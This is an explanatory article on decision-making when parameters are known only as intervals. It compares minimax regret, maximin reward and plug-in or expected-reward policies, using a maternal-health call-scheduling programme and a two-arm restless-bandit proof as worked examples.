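# Minimax regret and reward maximisation when parameters are known only as intervals

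## Choosing a policy when parameters are known only as intervals

Minimax regret is a criterion for making decisions when the decision-maker has a range for each unknown quantity but no probabilities within the range. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option for the true values of those quantities. The decision-maker works out the largest possible regret for each option and chooses the option for which it is smallest. The criterion originated in mathematical statistics around 1950. Economists now use it to study medical treatment and public policy, and computer scientists use it in planning, where earlier decisions affect later ones. The more familiar approach is to maximise reward, either for a single best guess at the unknown quantities or on average over many guesses.

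This problem arises in a health programme in India run by ARMMAN, a non-profit that sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to expectant and new mothers. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), an account of a five-year project to schedule the programme's phone calls, reports that roughly 22% of the mothers drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but the programme has about 200,000 mothers enrolled at any one time and staff for about 1,000 such calls a week (*Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*, 2025).

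Whom to call depends on how each mother would respond. A call does little for someone who would keep listening anyway, or for someone who would stop regardless. Nobody knows the probabilities of these responses. The system that Verma and colleagues describe, which reached more than 350,000 mothers, estimated them from registration details such as age, education, income and phone ownership, and used the estimates to plan calls. Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Restless and Uncertain*, used the same programme as a test case and put an interval 0.5 wide around each estimate. A probability estimated at 0.4 could then be anything from 0.15 to 0.65. The planner must choose a calling rule without knowing the true value.

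### Where the intervals come from

One source of these intervals is limited data. Suppose health workers have called 40 similar mothers and 12 resumed listening. The estimate is 0.30, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.44. With 120 responses to 400 calls, it would run from about 0.26 to 0.34. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), builds ranges in this way. The planner allows every probability within a distance ε of the observed frequency, and can make ε smaller where there are more observations. Any guarantee derived from the intervals holds only if they contain the true values. Each 95% interval fails to do so in about one sample out of twenty, and twenty independent intervals all contain their true values only about 36% of the time.

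Sometimes the interval comes from asking a person. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) deals with rewards, which depend on what somebody wants and so cannot be learned by observing the environment. People find it very hard to put an exact number on how good an outcome is, but they can more easily say whether it is worth at least some amount b. A yes raises the lower bound to b and a no lowers the upper bound to b, so a few answers produce an interval, which the planner can narrow by asking more questions.

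A third kind of interval stays wide however much data arrives. Suppose workers call 1,000 mothers but can trace the later listening of only 700, of whom 350 resumed. If the other 300 may be missing for reasons related to listening, the true response rate could be anything from 0.35 (none of them resumed) to 0.65 (all of them did). Calling 10,000 mothers would not narrow the range if the same share were missing. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls such a quantity partially identified, meaning that the available information places it in a set of more than one value and a larger sample does not reduce that set to a single value. Manski complains that such ranges, now widespread in econometrics, remain almost absent from clinical research in medical journals.

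These intervals don't specify how likely the values inside them are. Treating all values as equally likely, or using the midpoint, adds an assumption that goes beyond what the planner knows. The midpoint also depends on the units. If between 10% and 50% of calls succeed, the midpoint is 30%, or about 3.3 calls per success. Expressed as calls per success, the same range runs from 2 to 10, and its midpoint is 6, which is a success rate of about 17%.

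A plain list of intervals also omits any link between the parameters. For example, a poor phone network might lower every mother's response at once, but the list still allows half of them to respond at the top of their range and half at the bottom. A planner who knows of such a link has to add it as a separate constraint.

### Policies, parameter settings and values

Here, a policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives an action for each state the decision-maker might face. The simplest case is a one-off choice, with one state and one action to pick. The standard model for a series of connected decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards for each step, and transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance of moving to a particular next state, and it depends only on the current state and action.

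Verma and colleagues model each mother as a small MDP with weekly steps. She is in the engaging state if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and in the non-engaging state otherwise. The two actions are to call her or not. The reward is 1 for an engaging week and 0 otherwise. The model needs four probabilities per mother: her chance of engaging next week from either state, with or without a call. In one trial, health workers could call 300 mothers a week from a group of 3,000, so the planner needed 12,000 probabilities to choose whom to call.

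A parameter setting, written w, assigns one exact value to every uncertain parameter, each taken from its interval. W stands for the set of all such settings. The value of a policy π under w is the expected total reward that π would earn if w were the truth:

V(π, w) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E averages over randomness in the process, such as whether a particular mother picks up the phone, but not over w.

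An uncertain MDP is an MDP in which the planner knows only a set that contains the true rewards or transition probabilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for a finite list of candidate MDPs, while *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses "robust MDP" for a model with a continuous set of transition probabilities. Here, "uncertain MDP" covers both.

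An example from Grand-Clément is small enough to solve by hand. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action A leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p. Action B swaps these probabilities. The process returns to the start from either state, and the only reward is 1 for each visit to the good state. With γ = 0.9, always taking A has the value p × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), which is 4.74p, and always taking B has the value 4.74(1 − p). If the planner knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.9, they can't tell which action is better, because A is better when p is above 0.5 and B is better when it is below.

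### Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Write V*(w) for the value of the best policy under the setting w. The regret of a policy π under w is

V*(w) − V(π, w)

It is never negative, and it comes in the same units as the reward, which for the health programme means weeks of listening. The best policy may differ from one setting to the next, so V*(w) is a moving benchmark: nobody could be sure of attaining it without knowing w. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over all the settings in W, and a minimax-regret policy is one that solves

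min over π of max over w in W of [V*(w) − V(π, w)]

The planner commits to a policy π before the parameter setting w is chosen. We can imagine that an opponent, usually called nature, sees π and then picks the w that makes the policy's regret largest. Nature is a device for finding the worst case, and the calculation does not assume that the world is hostile.

In the example, nature's best reply to either policy lies at one end of the interval:

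| Policy | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.9 | Regret at p = 0.3 | Regret at p = 0.9 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.42 | 4.26 | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Always B | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

The minimax-regret choice between these two policies is always A. A planner who assumed p = 0.4 and maximised reward would choose B and could lose twice as much.

As Regan and Boutilier state, if a policy has maximum regret δ, no other policy can outperform it by more than δ in expected value, whichever parameter setting is true. This bounds only the shortfall relative to other policies, so a policy with small regret may still earn little in settings where every policy earns little. Two rival criteria are based on reward itself. Maximin reward maximises the lowest value over W, and expected reward averages value over a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings.

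A wide interval does not necessarily mean large regret. Not knowing the exact value matters when the interval straddles the point at which the best action changes. If the interval for p had run from 0.55 to 0.9, always taking A would have been best throughout, with a maximum regret of zero, and the planner would have had no reason to measure p more exactly. Manski makes the same point about a clinician choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. In the simpler versions of that choice, the clinician needs to know only whether the patient's probability of illness is above or below a threshold.

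The restriction to rules that depend only on the present state also matters. If p could only be 0 or 1, the outcome of the first action would show which, and a rule with memory could take the right action from then on. Grand-Clément proves that in this case a policy with memory guarantees more reward than any policy without it. Such a policy learns as it acts, and researchers who study learning use "regret" in a different sense.

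### Two other meanings of the word

In machine learning, regret usually means what an algorithm loses over many rounds while it is still learning. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round the player guesses a number between 0 and 1, then sees the true number and pays the squared error. The regret after T rounds is the player's total payment minus the total for the best single guess in hindsight:

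Regret(T) = Σ (xₜ − yₜ)² − min over x of Σ (x − yₜ)²

where xₜ is the guess and yₜ the true number in round t. A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if an adversary picks the numbers. After 1,000 rounds that is about 32 in total, or 0.03 a round, and the average goes on falling towards zero.

The planner's regret measures how much expected reward a fixed policy could lose because w is unknown. It does not involve rounds, and running the policy for longer does not reduce it, though data gathered before the choice may narrow the intervals. The learner's benchmark is the best fixed guess for the numbers that actually came up, whereas the planner compares expected values. If a health worker makes a sensible call and the mother happens not to answer, the planner's regret does not increase.

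In everyday use, regret is an emotion. Economists have modelled this emotion in regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out in 1982. In that theory, the regret people expect to feel enters their utility and helps to explain their choices. Minimax regret involves no feelings, and the planner may never learn how large the loss was, because running a programme under one calling rule does not show what another would have achieved. The statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the quantity, called it "loss". He disliked the name "regret" because he thought it was "charged with emotion" and would lead people to suppose the loss must become known. According to Orabona, the name seems to have come from John Milnor in 1951.

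### Origin in Wald and Savage

The idea began with Abraham Wald, whose 1950 book treated statistical decisions as two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) cites the book to show that Wald thought it reasonable to guard against the worst case when the statistician has no prior. Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and proposed measuring each act against the best act available in the same state of the world. He objected that the worst-case rule was "ultrapessimistic" when applied to raw payoffs, because it could leave people acting as though in complete ignorance however much evidence they had collected.

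The two proposals are equivalent if the best act in every state has a utility of zero, as Wald assumed. An act's shortfall from the best is then its utility with the sign reversed, so minimising the largest shortfall is the same as maximising the lowest utility, as Orabona notes. Without that assumption, the two rules can pick different acts. Savage claimed "little or no originality" for the change, although Wald had regarded it as a different proposal. Savage did not become an advocate of the rule. Regan and Boutilier say Savage suggested the criterion without endorsing it, and Savage's best-known book, published in 1954, develops a theory in which the decision-maker does hold probabilities, as personal degrees of belief.

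The meaning of regret used in learning also comes from Savage's definition. In 1957 James Hannan extended that definition to a sequence of games and designed a randomised method whose average regret approaches zero over time.

In economics, *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) dates the modern use of minimax regret to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski on choosing treatments from data, and finds that minimax has been the most widely used approach in the theory of policy choice since then. Planning researchers took up regret a few years later. Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with imprecise rewards, and Lutz and colleagues cite work on uncertain MDPs by Xu and Mannor in 2009, Ahmed and colleagues from 2013, and Rigter and colleagues in 2021. Killian and colleagues applied it to restless bandits, in which many small MDPs share one budget and keep changing whether or not anyone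 acts on them. This class of models is used to schedule ARMMAN's calls.

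## Reward maximisation, maximin reward and minimax regret compared

According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), the three prominent criteria in classical decision theory are expected reward, minimax regret and maximin reward. Each can lead to a different choice in the same problem.

Suppose a health programme must choose one of three calling schemes for the coming year. The only unknown is p, the probability that a new style of call works, and the planner knows only that p lies between 0 and 1. Each scheme's value is measured in thousands of weeks of listening. Scheme S does not use the new calls, so its value is 30 for every p. Scheme X relies on them entirely and has the value 100p. Scheme Y relies on them partly and has the value 20 + 58p.

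| Policy | Value at p = 0 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 1 | Regret at p = 0 | Regret at p = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| X | 0 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Y | 20 | 49 | 78 | 10 | 22 | 22 |

A policy's regret is its largest shortfall from any of the three schemes. Each shortfall is linear in p, so the maximum regret occurs at p = 0 or p = 1, and it is enough to check those two values.

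The maximin-reward policy is S, whose lowest value is 30, compared with 20 for Y and 0 for X. The midpoint policy is X, which earns 50 at p = 0.5, compared with 49 for Y and 30 for S. The minimax-regret policy is Y, with a maximum regret of 22, although a planner who may randomise can achieve a lower maximum. X earns only 1 more than Y at the midpoint, but it could earn 30 less than the best policy.

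Removing S from the table would switch the minimax-regret choice to X, which is better than Y at the midpoint of the interval. Critics hold this reversal against the criterion. With two options, the maximum regret of each is the most by which the other can beat it. When the gap between them changes linearly across the interval, the option that is ahead at the midpoint also has the larger possible lead, and so the smaller maximum regret. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) recounts a result that Manski derived in 2018 for a clinician choosing between two treatments, who knows a patient's probability of illness only as an interval. If the clinician must give one treatment outright, minimax regret selects the treatment that is better at the midpoint.

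### Two ways to maximise reward

"Maximising reward" can refer to two procedures. To get a plug-in policy, the planner assumes one parameter setting, usually an estimate, and finds the best policy for it. Economists also call this as-if optimisation. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls it the "mean value problem" when the planner assumes the expected value of every parameter. To get an expected-reward policy, the planner chooses the policy with the highest value averaged over a prior.

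In the table, the two procedures agree if the planner plugs in the mean of the prior. Write m for that mean. The average of 20 + 58p is 20 + 58m, whatever the shape of the prior, and the average of 100p is 100m. Y overtakes S when 20 + 58m = 30, and X overtakes Y when 100m = 20 + 58m, which gives:

- S is best if m is below 0.172;
- Y is best if m is between 0.172 and 0.476;
- X is best if m is above 0.476.

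A planner who is certain that p is 0.5 and a planner who thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 1 would both choose X. For the second planner, X earns either 0 or 100, but expected reward ignores this spread. The midpoint policy can still differ from the expected-reward policy, because the mean of a prior need not be the midpoint of the interval. With a mean of 0.3, Y earns 37.4 on average, while X and S each earn 30.

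Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) state in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* that, for one-off choices, maximising expected reward is the same as maximising reward at the mean parameters if value is linear in the unknown parameters. The rule also covers an MDP in which only the rewards are uncertain, because the value of a policy is linear in the rewards. Regan and Boutilier write this value as a sum in which each reward is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. Those numbers depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards.

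### When value is not linear

This agreement usually fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain. As Grand-Clément shows, the chance of being in a given state after t steps comes from the t-th power of the transition matrix. The value can therefore depend on the square, cube or higher powers of an unknown probability.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a process that pays 1 at every step until it ends. After each step it continues with probability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its value is 1/(1 − γx). With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 at x = 0, 1.82 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 1. Because the curve bends upwards, the average value over all x is 2.56, well above the 1.82 at the average x. Suppose the planner could instead take a certain payment of 2.2. The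 plug-in policy would take the payment, and the expected-reward policy would start the process.

This result requires x to be unknown but fixed. Benyamine and colleagues also consider a process in which x is redrawn at every step. Its expected value is 1.82, the same as the plug-in value, because a high x no longer lasts long enough to produce a long run of payments.

Links between parameters can have a similar effect. Suppose a scheme works only if a mother answers the phone, with probability p, and then keeps listening, with probability q, so that its value is 100pq. Each probability has a mean of 0.5. If p and q are independent, the expected value is 25, which is also the plug-in value. If they are always equal, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the expected value is about 33. Scheme S, with a value of 30, is therefore better than the new scheme in the first case and worse in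 the second, but the plug-in calculation favours S in both.

In a simple version of a problem that William Brainard analysed in 1967, a central bank sets interest rates to move inflation by 1 point, and its loss is the square of the amount by which it misses. One unit of policy moves inflation by θ points, where θ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The plug-in choice, found by treating θ as 1, is to move policy by 1 unit, for an expected loss of 0.25. Moving it by 0.8 units reduces the expected loss to 0.20, because a smaller move has a less uncertain effect on inflation.

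In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) compared a Bayes rule with a plug-in rule in simulations based on US data. The Bayes rule minimises expected loss under a prior updated with the data, so it corresponds to an expected-reward policy. It had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule at 95.1% to 99.9% of the parameter settings they drew. The plug-in rule's median expected regret was almost eight times that of the Bayes rule when the central bank surprised the public each quarter, and about three times when the bank announced its path in advance. The parameter settings came from the fitted model of the economy, so the simulations don't show how either rule performs if that model is wrong.

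### Expected regret and expected reward give the same ranking

These comparisons measure regret on average. For a planner with a single prior, minimising expected regret always gives the same policy as maximising expected reward. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the short proof. The expected regret of a policy π is

E[V*(w) − V(π, w)] = E[V*(w)] − E[V(π, w)]

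where E now averages over the prior. The first term on the right, the average of the benchmark, does not contain π, so it is the same number for every policy the planner might choose. Expected regret is therefore smallest for the policy whose expected reward is largest. The proof does not need value to be linear.

In the table's example, if p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best scheme for each value earns 65 on average, halfway between 30 and 100. Subtracting the expected rewards of 30, 50 and 49 leaves expected regrets of 35 for S, 15 for X and 16 for Y. If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average best reward falls to 55.6 and the expected regrets fall to 25.6, 5.6 and 6.6. All four figures fall by 9.4, so X's expected regret is still 1 below Y's and 20 below S's.

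Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, split a policy's expected regret into two parts. The first is the expected regret of the policy that maximises expected reward, which arises because the true setting is unknown. The second is how much less expected reward the chosen policy earns than that policy. In the first calculation above, even the choice with the highest expected reward has an expected regret of 15 because p is unknown, and choosing Y adds 1.

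The choice between expected reward and minimax regret is a choice between averaging over a prior and taking a maximum without one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws this contrast, although it heads the discussion "Minimizing regret vs maximizing expected utility". A planner who averages over a prior makes the same decision whether maximising expected reward or minimising expected regret.

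A planner who takes the worst case has to choose between maximin reward and minimax regret, because the benchmark no longer cancels. Regret is highest for S at p = 1, where the best scheme earns 100, and for X at p = 0, where the best scheme earns 30. The benchmark therefore differs between policies and can change their ranking.

Lim and Park point out that the same thing happens with a set of priors. Suppose the planner thinks p is either 0 or 1, with a probability between 0.45 and 0.8 that p = 1. The lowest expected reward over these priors is 46.1 for Y, 45 for X and 30 for S, so a planner using maximin reward would choose Y. The largest expected regret is 16.5 for X, 19.6 for Y and 56 for S, so a planner using minimax regret would choose X, which is bolder than Y.

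### Why researchers call maximin reward conservative

Manski describes maximin reward as "intentionally ultra-conservative", and *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) calls its policies overly conservative. In the table, choosing S over Y gains 10 if p = 0 and loses 48 if p = 1. The maximin-reward policy would be S however large that loss was, and it would still be S if X's reward at p = 1 were 1,000 instead of 100.

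Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares the criteria for two treatments, A and B, whose effects lie in the intervals [L_A, U_A] and [L_B, U_B]. A maximin-reward planner compares only the lower bounds, L_A and L_B. A minimax-regret planner uses all four bounds, because the maximum regret is U_B − L_A for A and U_A − L_B for B.

Maximin reward also gives great weight to settings in which every policy does badly. Suppose the phone network might fail, which would multiply every value in the table by a factor c between 0 and 1. At c = 0 all three schemes earn nothing, so maximin reward does not distinguish between them. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this point about reinforcement learning, where the possible settings could include one in which all rewards are zero. If c could fall no lower than 0.01, the lowest values would be 0.3 for S,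 0.2 for Y and 0 for X. Maximin reward would choose S because it earns 0.1 more than Y in a near-total failure, even though Y earns 48 more when the network and the new calls both work.

The maximum regrets remain 70, 30 and 22 in both cases. When the network fails, no scheme could have done much better than any other, so regret is close to zero. Kitagawa and Martinalli write that regret subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss, so it gives more weight to settings where the decision can make a difference.

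In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) planned ranger patrols to protect wildlife from poachers, knowing only a range for how attractive each part of a park was to poachers. They chose minimax regret partly because it is less conservative than maximin reward. If some values in the ranges would leave few animals alive under any patrol plan, a maximin-reward planner would design the patrols around those values.

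A medical trial illustrates Savage's objection that maximin reward can make evidence useless. Suppose an existing treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one might cure anywhere from 0% to 100%. A planner could adopt the new treatment if it does well enough in a trial. But if its true cure rate is 30%, it might still do well by luck, so the expected cure rate under this rule would be below 50%. Never adopting the new treatment guarantees 50%, so that is the maximin-reward rule, however large the trial. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a general version of this result and calls the outcome a "no-data rule". By contrast, *Econometrics For Decision Making* reports that in common trials with equal groups, the minimax-regret rule is close to choosing whichever treatment had the better average result.

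The same thing can happen with a vote, which shows what each person prefers but not by how much. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows people's current welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how they vote on a new policy. Suppose everyone is now at 0.6 and 90% vote for the policy. Supporters would end up between 0.6 and 1, and opponents between 0 and 0.6, so the new average would lie between 0.54 and 0.96. The maximin-reward choice is to reject the policy, even if 99% vote for it. The maximum regret is 0.36 for rejecting the policy and 0.06 for adopting it, so the minimax-regret choice is to adopt it.

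*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* cites a debate about whether minimax regret, like maximin reward, can lead planners to ignore data. It concludes that the concern is more serious for maximin reward in models of realistic decisions.

Giving less weight to far-fetched settings works poorly with maximin reward. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* multiplies the outcome in each setting by a number that shows how fully the setting belongs among the possibilities. With minimax regret, a low number shrinks the regret in a doubtful setting, so that setting matters less, but with maximin reward it shrinks the reward, which can make the doubtful setting the worst case. If p = 1 had a weight of 0.1, Y's value there would fall from 78 to 7.8, below the 20 it earns at p = 0. The adjusted versions of expected reward and minimax regret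 meet the paper's conditions for reasonable choice, but the adjusted maximin rule violates two.

### When a guaranteed floor is the aim

Maximin reward is still the right criterion when the planner needs to guarantee a level of reward. If a funder will close any programme that earns less than 25, S is the only safe choice, because it guarantees 30 whatever the value of p. Y guarantees only that no other scheme would have earned more than 22 extra, and it earns just 20 if p = 0.

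A planner who can express the harm of closure in weeks of listening could include it in the values instead. Suppose closure is equivalent to losing c thousand weeks of listening. The maximum regret of Y becomes 10 + c once c is above 12, and that of X becomes 30 + c, while that of S stays at 70. If c is more than 60, S is the minimax-regret policy as well. Maximin reward is more useful when the floor is a legal duty or a promise that the planner will not trade against other gains.

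A programme that requires a floor does not always need the highest possible one. If it needed only 15, both S and Y would be safe, and the planner could choose between them on other grounds. Minimax regret would then favour Y, while maximin reward would still favour S, giving up 48 at p = 1 for protection the programme did not need.

Maximin reward also suits a contest with a real opponent who gains whatever the planner loses. Such an opponent would try to minimise the planner's reward, regardless of how much better another policy might have done.

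Planners can also compare policies on several measures before choosing a criterion. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, warn that guarding against an unlikely worst case may cause losses in other situations. They look for policies that no other policy matches or beats in the worst, average and best cases together. All three schemes in the table pass this test if the midpoint serves as the average case. Moving from Y to S raises the worst case by 10 but lowers the average case by 19 and the best case by 48. Moving from Y to X lowers the worst case by 20 but raises the average case by 1 and the best case by 22.

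## The two-arm proof that regret can grow without limit

In the example of the three calling schemes, the midpoint policy had a maximum regret of 30, compared with 22 for the minimax-regret policy. Killian and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 of *Restless and Uncertain* that, when a planner knows transition probabilities only as intervals, the maximum regret of a reward-maximising policy can exceed that of a minimax-regret policy by an arbitrarily large amount. The same proof appears as Proposition 3 in an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Restless Bandits* (Killian, Biswas and colleagues, 2021).

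### Restless bandits

The proposition concerns restless bandits. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a planner faces several processes, called arms, and can act on only a few of them at each step. In the classic version, an arm's state changes only when the planner acts on it (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). Peter Whittle dropped that assumption in 1988, and arms that can change state by themselves became known as restless. The mothers in ARMMAN's programme fit this description because a mother may stop listening, or start again, in a week when nobody calls her.

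The limit on actions links the arms, since calling one mother leaves one fewer call for the others. A group of 3,000 mothers with two states each has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, far too many to work through one by one. Niño-Mora reports that restless bandit problems are in general PSPACE-hard, even when the result of every action is certain. This means they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

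Planners therefore usually rely on a shortcut that Whittle proposed. An arm's Whittle index is the subsidy for leaving the arm alone that would make acting and not acting equally good, and the planner acts on the arms with the highest indices. One version of the system that Verma and colleagues describe calculates each mother's index as if her predicted probabilities were exact, and schedules calls to the mothers with the highest indices. This is a plug-in policy, the kind the proposition is about.

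### The proof

Two arms, A and B, both start in a bad state. The planner can act once, on one arm. Acting on A moves it to a good state with probability p_A, and acting on B moves it to a good state with probability p_B. An arm left alone stays bad. A good arm gives a reward of R, and a bad arm gives nothing. Each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, regardless of the other. The planner is like a health worker who has time to call only one of two mothers who have stopped listening, and who knows nothing about how either would respond.

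Let a be the probability that the planner acts on A, so that 1 − a is the probability of acting on B. The value of this policy is

R × [a·p_A + (1 − a)·p_B]

The best policy acts on whichever arm has the higher probability of success. If that is A, the planner's regret is R(1 − a)(p_A − p_B), which is largest when p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, where it equals R(1 − a). If B is the better arm, the largest regret is Ra, at p_A = 0 and p_B = 1. The maximum regret is therefore R times the larger of a and 1 − a. It is smallest when a = 0.5, so the minimax-regret policy is an even split, with a maximum regret of R/2.

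To maximise reward, the planner has to assume values for p_A and p_B. In this problem an arm's Whittle index is R times its assumed probability, because that is what acting on it would earn on average. There are three cases:

- If the planner assumes that p_A is higher, the best policy is always to act on A. Nature can set p_A = 0 and p_B = 1, for a regret of R.
- If the planner assumes that p_B is higher, the best policy is always to act on B, and the maximum regret is again R.
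- If the planner assumes that they are equal, every split between the arms looks equally good. The maximum regret is somewhere between R/2 and R, depending on which split the planner picks.

A planner who assumes that one arm is better, even by 0.01, therefore has a maximum regret that exceeds the even split's by R/2. This difference is 5 when R = 10 and 500 when R = 1,000, and it grows without limit as R increases.

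In the case of equal probabilities, both intervals have their midpoint at 0.5, so a midpoint planner faces a tie and might happen to choose the even split. Killian and colleagues rule this out by changing one of the rewards.

### A variant that breaks the tie

Suppose that arm B pays R − 1 instead of R, with R greater than 1. A planner who assumes that p_A and p_B are equal and above zero now always acts on A, because A pays slightly more. If the truth is p_A = 0 and p_B = 1, this policy earns nothing while the best policy earns R − 1, so its maximum regret is R − 1.

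Killian and colleagues again use an even split as the minimax-regret policy, and take nature's reply to be p_A = 0 and p_B = 1, which gives a regret of (R − 1)/2. The opposite reply, p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, is slightly worse for the planner. The even split then earns R/2 when the best policy would earn R, so its maximum regret is R/2.

A slightly uneven split does better. The planner could lose R(1 − a) if only A would have succeeded, and (R − 1)a if only B would have. Raising a reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

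R(1 − a) = (R − 1)a, which gives a = R/(2R − 1)

The minimax-regret policy acts on A with this probability, and its maximum regret is R(R − 1)/(2R − 1).

| R | Probability of acting on A in the minimax-regret policy | Maximum regret of that policy | Maximum regret of the even split | Maximum regret of always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.526 | 4.74 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 49.75 | 50 | 99 |
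| 1,000 | 0.500 | 499.75 | 500 | 999 |

The same split follows from a general rule for two treatments in *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023), which credits the rule to earlier work by Manski. Suppose one treatment's advantage over the other lies between τ_L < 0 and τ_U > 0. The minimax-regret rule gives that treatment with probability τ_U/(τ_U − τ_L), which balances the worst losses from the two possible mistakes. Here A could beat B by as much as R or trail it by as much as R − 1, so the rule chooses A with probability R/(2R − 1).

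The proposition still holds after this correction. The maximum regret of always acting on A exceeds the minimum achievable by (R − 1)²/(2R − 1), which is 4.26 when R = 10 and 499.25 when R = 1,000. The even split is also enough to prove the result. The minimax-regret policy can't have a higher maximum regret than the even split, so the gap is at least R/2 − 1, which grows without limit.

The reward maximiser gains very little by taking this risk. Suppose R = 10 and the planner assumes that both probabilities are 0.5. Always acting on A then has a value of 5, compared with 4.76 for the minimax-regret policy. The planner gains 0.24 if the assumption is right, but its maximum regret is 4.26 higher. When R = 1,000, the gain is still only about 0.25.

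Killian and colleagues conclude that any reward-maximising policy can have arbitrarily bad regret. This is slightly too strong, because some assumed values make the two arms tie. With R = 10, a planner who assumes p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.5 expects 4.5 from either arm and might choose a good split by chance. Without a tie, the planner always acts on a single arm, and the maximum regret is R − 1 if that arm is A and R if it is B.

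### What the proof relies on

The proof measures the gap as a difference in units of reward. In the original version, this difference grows with R, but always acting on A has exactly twice the maximum regret of the even split whether R is 10 or 1,000.

The rewards must also be able to grow without limit. In any single problem with bounded rewards, regret can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. In the trial by Verma and colleagues with 3,000 mothers in each group, calls went out for six weeks, so no policy could have lost more than 18,000 weeks of listening in that time. The proposition instead compares a series of problems with larger and larger rewards. In the original version, R can grow even through a change of units. If success is worth one week of listening, the gap is half a week, or 84 hours, or 5,040 minutes.

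Regret can also grow with the number of arms, even if the reward from each arm is at most 1. Suppose a planner can call 1,000 of 2,000 mothers, knows nothing about how any of them would respond, and receives a reward of 1 for each success. A plug-in policy picks 1,000 particular mothers. In the worst case, all of those calls fail and all the other mothers would have responded, so the regret is 1,000. Choosing 1,000 mothers at random halves the maximum regret to 500.

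However, the gap in maximum regret depends on what share of the group the calls can reach. ARMMAN has 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 mothers. If only 1,000 mothers would respond, a random selection reaches five of them on average. Its maximum regret is 995, the lowest any policy can guarantee. The plug-in policy's is still 1,000, so the gap has fallen from 500 to 5. The two-arm example makes minimax regret look especially useful because a single action covers half of the arms.

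Intervals from 0 to 1 make the gap as wide as possible for a given R. If both intervals instead run from 0.16 to 0.44, like the earlier interval based on 40 calls, the true probabilities can differ by at most 0.28. In the original version of the problem, always acting on A then has a maximum regret of 0.28R, and the even split has 0.14R. With 400 calls for each and intervals from 0.26 to 0.34, these figures fall to 0.08R and 0.04R. The gap still grows with R, but much more slowly. If the intervals did not overlap, a plug-in policy would have no regret.

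Nature must also be free to choose the two probabilities separately. If the planner knew that p_A and p_B were always equal, perhaps because both depended on the same phone network, always acting on A would have zero regret in both versions of the problem.

The policy with the lower regret is randomised, and nature has to choose the probabilities before the planner makes the random draw. If the planner had to name one arm in advance, the maximum regret in the variant would be R − 1 for always A and R for always B. The minimax-regret choice would then be always A, which is also the midpoint policy, so there would be no gap.

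The proof concerns a plug-in policy. Killian and colleagues write that a planner who maximises reward without considering robustness must optimise for one parameter setting. Averaging over a prior would not help in this example, because value is linear in p_A and p_B. Unless the prior's means produce a tie, a policy that maximises expected reward also always acts on the same arm and has the same maximum regret as the plug-in policy.

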